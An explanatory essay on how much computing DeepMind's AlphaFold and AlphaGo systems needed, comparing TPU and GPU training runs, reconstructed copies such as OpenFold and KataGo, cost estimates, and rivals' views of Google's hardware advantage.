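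RoseTTAFold trained for 30 days on eight V100 GPUs, according to *LightRoseTTA*, a paper on a smaller successor. That is 5,760 GPU-hours. DeepMind equated the 128 TPU cores it used for AlphaFold 2 with 100 to 200 GPUs. By that conversion, AlphaFold 2's 11 days of training took 26,400 to 52,800 GPU-hours, five to nine times RoseTTAFold's total.

On the proteins from the 2020 contest, RoseTTAFold was more accurate than the other leading methods but less accurate than AlphaFold 2. Baek and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold 2 may have done better partly because their own hardware limited the size of the networks they could try. They also mention differences in design and the greater amount of computing AlphaFold 2 used for each prediction. The last explanation now looks weak, because the repeated runs added little accuracy.

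Limited memory restricted RoseTTAFold. The group could not train the network on whole large proteins, so it used excerpts totalling 260 amino acids, and the network could consider only the top 1,000 related sequences. But AlphaFold 2 also trained on excerpts, and in the first stage of training they were at most as long as RoseTTAFold's. AlphaFold 2's advantage in memory was clearer in the second stage, when it used longer excerpts and several thousand related sequences.

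OpenFold is a closer test of whether AlphaFold 2 needed TPUs, because it copies the design exactly. DeepMind had released the trained network but not the training code. AlQuraishi's group and its collaborators, some of them at Nvidia, wrote their own training code and trained a network from scratch on 44 A100 GPUs in about 50,000 GPU-hours. AlphaFold 2 was trained in batches of 128 proteins, more than the number of GPUs they had, so they processed three groups of 44 before each update to the weights. OpenFold matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy on nearly 200 recently determined structures and on proteins from the 2022 CASP contest.

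Nvidia later reported that OpenFold trained in just over 8 days on 128 A100s, 27% faster than AlphaFold 2 on "128 TPUs". This repeats the confusion between cores and chips. Nvidia used twice as many chips as DeepMind, so OpenFold was slower per chip. The table compares the training runs. Chip-hours are calculated from the published hardware and times, except for OpenFold's first run, where the number of days is the calculated figure.

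| | Chips | Training time | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, one network | 64 TPUs (third generation) | 11 days | 16,900 |
| RoseTTAFold | 8 V100s | 30 days | 5,760 |
| OpenFold, first run | 44 A100s | about 47 days | 50,000 |
| OpenFold, run by Nvidia | 128 A100s | over 8 days | about 25,000 |
| *FastFold* | 256, then 512 A100s | 2.81 days | 17,000–35,000 |

The TPUs were efficient, but training AlphaFold 2's network did not require them. A group with 44 GPUs could train it to the same accuracy in under two months. OpenFold is weaker evidence that such a group could have invented AlphaFold 2, because its developers had DeepMind's published design to follow. They also used AlphaFold 2 to predict about 270,000 of their training structures, so they did not have to train a preliminary network.

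Ahdritz and colleagues also found evidence that the design mattered more than the amount of data. They trained OpenFold on only 1,000 protein chains, less than 1% of the full set, and it scored 0.64 on a measure of local accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The first AlphaFold, trained on more than 100,000 chains, had a median score of 0.62 in the 2018 contest. The two scores come from different sets of proteins, and CASP picks hard ones, so "100× more data efficient", as Ahdritz and colleagues put it, is only a rough figure. OpenFold also had more to work with than the 1,000 chains, since it could still use the related sequences, which contain a lot of information about structure.

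### What academic groups lacked

Within days of the 2020 conference, AlQuraishi wrote about why DeepMind had built AlphaFold 2 and no university had. He credited the members of the team first, and thought that different people, even at DeepMind, would probably have had a different outcome. He then credited the way DeepMind organises research. Its scientists have few administrative duties and stay in the same job for years, while university laboratories constantly lose trained students and postdocs. DeepMind's scientists also work towards a shared result. The conference abstract on AlphaFold 2 named 18 joint first authors, which AlQuraishi thought university incentives would not allow, because academics have to build individual reputations.

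AlQuraishi wrote that resources helped and should not be underestimated, but he ranked them below people and organisation. His own experience suggests that computing mattered somewhat more during the research than in the final training. His group had spent two years on networks that work directly with atoms in three-dimensional space, as he believed AlphaFold 2 also did, and the computing required had slowed the group down. A laboratory with enough computing for one 11-day training run may still be unable to test dozens of ideas at once. AlQuraishi did not have DeepMind's full method when he wrote, but OpenFold's later success with 44 GPUs supports his view that the hardware for the final run was not the main obstacle.

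He also saw a drawback in DeepMind's approach. He argued that if several groups had taken ten years to solve the problem, instead of DeepMind's four, they would have published more ideas along the way, some of them useful elsewhere. He still preferred having AlphaFold 2.

### AlphaFold 3, from 2024

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and potential drugs. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) describe a simpler network that does less processing of related sequences. It starts from randomly placed atoms and removes the noise step by step to produce a structure.

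The released program needs a recent Nvidia GPU, according to its installation guide, *Installation and Running Your First Prediction*, and DeepMind checked the program's numerical accuracy on A100s and H100s. The GPU requirement applies to prediction and is poor evidence of how DeepMind trained the network, since AlphaFold 2 was trained on TPUs and then ran on GPUs.

Outsiders have since also run AlphaFold 3 on TPUs. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) reports 13,499 runs on 230 targets, using two types of TPU, three types of Nvidia GPU and CPUs. As its title indicates, changing the hardware can change which prediction ranks first, even with the same random seed. A laboratory can therefore choose its chips by price and availability, but it may need to record which ones it used so that others can reproduce its results.

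Several groups have also built models in the style of AlphaFold 3. According to a training course by EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute, one of them, Boltz-2, is competitive with other such models but still slightly behind AlphaFold 3, particularly at predicting how antibodies bind to their targets.

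## How outsiders judged DeepMind's advantage in computing, 2016–2026

When Google revealed the TPU in May 2016, it called the chip "the secret sauce for AlphaGo in Korea" in a statement that Data Center Knowledge printed. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on stage that the TPU's performance per watt was "orders of magnitude higher" than that of any CPU or GPU on sale. Outsiders had little data to check these claims against until Google published its benchmark in 2017. The Future of Life Institute's *What Google's TPUs Mean for AI Timing and Safety* compared the TPU with Nvidia's newest GPUs, which used part of their silicon for high-precision arithmetic that neural networks do not need. It questioned whether omitting those circuits could account for even a tenfold gain.

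DeepMind gave more of the credit to algorithms than to computing. *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go*, a news report in *Nature* on the October 2017 release of AlphaGo Zero, quoted DeepMind's David Silver as saying that "algorithms matter much more than either computing or data available". AlphaGo Zero played on four TPUs instead of 48, but those figures exclude the TPUs that played the practice games, which DeepMind had not disclosed. *Scientific American* reported that AlphaGo Zero's training "involved four TPUs", though that was the number it played on.

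Two months later, after AlphaZero's chess results, the industry analyst Brad Shimmin took the opposite view in *The Chess Dominance of Google’s AlphaZero Teaches Us More About Chips*. He accepted that good software explained how AlphaZero beat Stockfish while searching far fewer positions, but argued that it mastered chess in four hours through the "sheer, brute force" of 5,000 TPUs. He was right that the four hours depended on the number of chips, but the method would presumably still have worked with fewer, only more slowly. Shimmin also wrote that a TPU could make 225,000 predictions per second, against about 5,000 for a CPU. Those figures must come from a much smaller network, because AlphaZero evaluated only about 20,000 chess positions per second on each TPU.

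### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero revived an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI safety, and the economist Robin Hanson had been having since 2008. It was about "foom", the idea that a single AI project could improve so fast that it got far ahead of the rest of the world. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted the program as evidence for his view that this could happen. He understood Hanson to be arguing that AI would need a lot of accumulated knowledge about each subject and components from many specialised companies, so no laboratory could get far ahead alone. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, used one fairly simple network and was superhuman within three days.

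Hanson replied that computer science had long produced simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero had added one more. He argued that most real problems still require complicated combinations of tools, and he expected that any AI able to do most of the work in an economy would too. He therefore considered one program that relied mainly on one tool to be weak evidence either way.

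Yudkowsky mentioned hardware only once in the exchange, writing that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason was Google's TPUs, DeepMind's expertise, or both. Hanson did not address this in his reply. The point deserved more attention, because a lead based on scarce chips ends when rivals get their own or find a way to need fewer. AlphaGo Zero's three-day training time also depended partly on how many TPUs Google had. With a tenth as many, the same practice games would have taken a month.

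### What OpenAI's founders wrote about Google

OpenAI's founders were privately discussing Google's hardware at about the same time. Their emails became public through OpenAI's blog and co-founder Elon Musk's later lawsuit against the company. In February 2016, a few weeks before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that "powerful ideas are produced by top people" and that large clusters of computers were less important.

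Emails released by OpenAI (2024) show that by June 2017 he had changed his mind and thought 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. In the past, he wrote, Google could use its extra chips to run more experiments but not to finish a large one sooner, so a university laboratory could still compete. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of GPUs in one experiment, and the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger. Each of OpenAI's experiments on the video game Dota 2, for example, already used more than 1,000 processor cores.

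In July, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had about 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. He believed that DeepMind allowed each researcher 50 GPUs and had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo. DeepMind has never reported using 5,000 GPUs for AlphaGo, but that December it disclosed using 5,000 TPUs for AlphaZero's practice games. Sutskever may have heard the correct number but mistaken the TPUs for GPUs.

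Sutskever wanted OpenAI to expand to 5,000 GPUs, spending at most $12 million, and then to secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage". Someone had offered to build a card with four chips within two years. Sutskever called it "effectively TPU 3.0" and thought that enough of them would put OpenAI almost level with Google. He thought a design from a start-up called Cerebras was even better, and OpenAI's founders discussed merging with the company.

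Musk became more pessimistic, and in January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He was reacting to a chart of paper submissions rather than to Google's chips. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to lead AI at Tesla, had sent him the chart, which showed that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading conference, while the top universities had submitted 20 to 30 each.

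Later that day, in an email included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Karpathy argued that the core algorithms had changed little since the 1990s and that progress came mainly from computing, data and infrastructure. He wrote that Google could copy any algorithm OpenAI published and run it at a larger scale. He listed TPUs among Google's strengths, and saw no way for OpenAI to raise comparable money within a decade except by attaching itself to Tesla. Greg Brockman, another founder, disagreed about Tesla but agreed about hardware, and put custom AI chips and a massive data centre first in his list of what OpenAI had to build over the next three years.

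The emails are good evidence of what DeepMind's rivals feared, but weaker evidence of what computing power DeepMind had. Sutskever was also asking for a bigger budget, and Musk was arguing for a larger role for Tesla.

OpenAI's founders described the same fear at the 2026 trial, where they were opponents. Musk testified that Google had had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent", according to an Associated Press report carried in Wang's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he almost did not start the company because Google seemed hopelessly far ahead, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

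Brockman's testimony suggests that Google's lead was less secure than that. Lawler and Lopatto (2026), covering the trial for The Verge, report him saying that DeepMind was working on a similar project with a different game but "had nothing" yet. OpenAI had trained its first Dota program on 16 processor cores, then doubled the number every week, and the program kept improving at the same rate. If he is right, DeepMind was behind OpenAI despite having far more hardware.

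### "AI and Compute"

In May 2018 OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, which estimated how much calculation well-known AI systems had needed for training. It used two methods:

operations = operations per example × 3 × number of examples × passes through the data

operations = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

The 3 in the first formula accounts for the extra arithmetic that training requires. In the second formula, utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves. OpenAI usually assumed a third for GPUs. For AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning in 2012, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

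OpenAI estimated that training AlphaGo Zero took about 1,700 petaflop/s-days, 300,000 times as much computing as AlexNet. It aimed to be correct within a factor of two to three, so the true figure could be from about 600 to 5,000. The post shows worked examples for AlexNet and several other systems but not for AlphaGo Zero. If the 40-day run used 1,400 first-generation TPUs, their combined peak would have allowed about 5,200 petaflop/s-days, and a third of that is close to OpenAI's estimate. The agreement may be luck, because in Google's benchmark the TPU ran what was almost certainly AlphaGo's network at more than three-quarters of its peak speed, and at that rate the total would be about 4,000.

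Only about 4 petaflop/s-days of AlphaGo Zero's training computation went into adjusting the network's weights, far less than the 79 that OpenAI estimated for Google's translation system. AlphaGo Zero was at the top of OpenAI's chart because of the computation used for its practice games. AlphaFold 2 had no practice games, and each of its networks probably needed no more than a hundredth of AlphaGo Zero's total.

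OpenAI found that the computing used in the largest training runs had grown about tenfold a year since 2012. It thought custom hardware such as TPUs had contributed, but that the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them, which any company with enough money could also do.

### What AlphaGo Zero cost

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for the forecasting project AI Impacts, Carey (2018) estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million. Other estimates range from under $3 million to $35 million, largely because they measure different things.

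| Source | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, in *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go* | Buying the hardware | $25 million |
| Hassabis, as quoted by Carey | Buying hardware that other projects also used | Up to $35 million |
| OpenAI | Buying the hardware for the largest training runs of the time | Under $10 million |
| *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* | Renting TPUs for the 3-day run | $3.0 million |
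| *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* | Renting TPUs for the 40-day run | $35.4 million |
| Carey | The final run at Google's own costs | About $3 million |
| Carey | All computing, including earlier experiments | About $10 million |

The two $35 million figures are unrelated, since one is a purchase price and the other is a rental bill. The *Nature* report applies Hassabis's figure of $25 million to the four TPUs in the match machine. That would make each chip worth about $6 million, so he must have meant the much larger set used for training.

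The rental figures are too high. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* prices each TPU at $6.50 an hour, but when Google announced that price in February 2018, it was for a "Cloud TPU", a board holding four second-generation chips. Google did not rent out the first-generation chips that AlphaGo Zero most likely used. The post also assumes four TPUs for each practice game, when one is more likely. Correcting only the number of chips reduces the estimated cost to about $750,000 for the 3-day run and $9 million for the 40-day run. Also pricing each chip at a quarter of the board's price would lower these estimates to about $190,000 and $2.2 million.

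Carey estimated that the final run cost Google $3 million. He divided the $35 million rental bill by ten, assuming that cloud customers pay about ten times what computing costs Google, so his estimate is probably at least four times too high as well. His $10 million estimate for the whole project also uses Hassabis's hardware figure, so it does not depend on the rental price alone.

An error of this size mattered little for Carey's purpose, which was to estimate how long the largest training runs could keep growing tenfold a year. Allowing for falling chip prices, he calculated that the cost of such a run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from $10 million, it would reach $20 billion in roughly four years, which is about a year's research budget at Amazon or Google. If AlphaGo Zero had cost only $1 million, companies would have reached that limit little more than a year later.

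### Copies without Google's chips

Outsiders rebuilt DeepMind's game programs on GPUs. Facebook released ELF OpenGo, a copy of AlphaZero for Go, in May 2018, seven months after DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian et al., 2019) reports that the program became superhuman after nine days on 2,000 GPUs and won all 20 games against top professionals. Leela Chess Zero, for which volunteers generated practice games on their own computers, beat Stockfish in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2019.

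David Wu reported in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) that his program, KataGo, overtook ELF OpenGo's final version after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 GPUs, with about a fiftieth of the computing. Among other changes, he had KataGo search most practice moves only briefly and a random minority in depth, which produced more finished games for the same amount of computing. He also had the network predict who would own each point on the board at the end, which gave it far more to learn from in each game than the result alone.

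These programs provide part of the answer to Yudkowsky's question. Nobody needed TPUs to copy AlphaGo Zero, although at first a quick copy took a fleet of GPUs that few organisations had. By 2019 a small group could do it. Being first was harder, as it was with AlphaFold 2. DeepMind had to use its computing power without knowing what results it would get, whereas Facebook, Wu and the volunteers knew that AlphaGo Zero's method worked and had DeepMind's papers to follow. Karpathy had warned that Google could copy whatever OpenAI published, but others could copy DeepMind's published work just as easily.

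### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained on Nvidia GPUs in Microsoft's data centres, in November 2022. Within weeks The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". It was now hard to argue that Google's computing power would keep it ahead, as OpenAI's founders had feared in 2018.

ChatGPT relies on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that others were free to copy. No other Google research helped OpenAI as much. *AI and Compute* lists the transformer paper among important results that needed little computing, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, or about 1/19,000 of AlphaGo Zero's total.

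Building ChatGPT was expensive, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computers. Microsoft later told the European Commission that only Google could stay at the forefront of AI without outside help, Techzine reported. It argued that Google would have no competition without partnerships like the one between Microsoft and OpenAI. This argument clearly served Microsoft's interests, but OpenAI's founders had privately reached much the same conclusion years earlier.

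Google has since become a major supplier to its competitors. In October 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a deal for up to one million TPUs, worth tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic also uses chips from Amazon and Nvidia. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that TPUs were not generally available, but a rival can now order more of them than DeepMind reported using for AlphaZero. By December 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic and OpenAI as well as Google.

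Google's remaining advantage may come more from money than from exclusive chips. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) quotes Hassabis saying that DeepMind felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions" about revenue, such as introducing advertisements. OpenAI was then testing advertisements and expected to lose $14 billion that year.

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of DeepMind's rival Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published on 4 December 2026, that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in what models can do in recent years. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. That is less than 700 times OpenAI's estimate of the computing used to train AlphaGo Zero. If training computing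 had grown tenfold a year since AlphaGo Zero, it would have increased more than a hundred million times by 2026.

Kaplan nevertheless called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true if laboratories find better algorithms by testing many ideas, since each test requires chips. In 2017, Sutskever had thought that running many experiments at once was much less useful than running one big experiment quickly.
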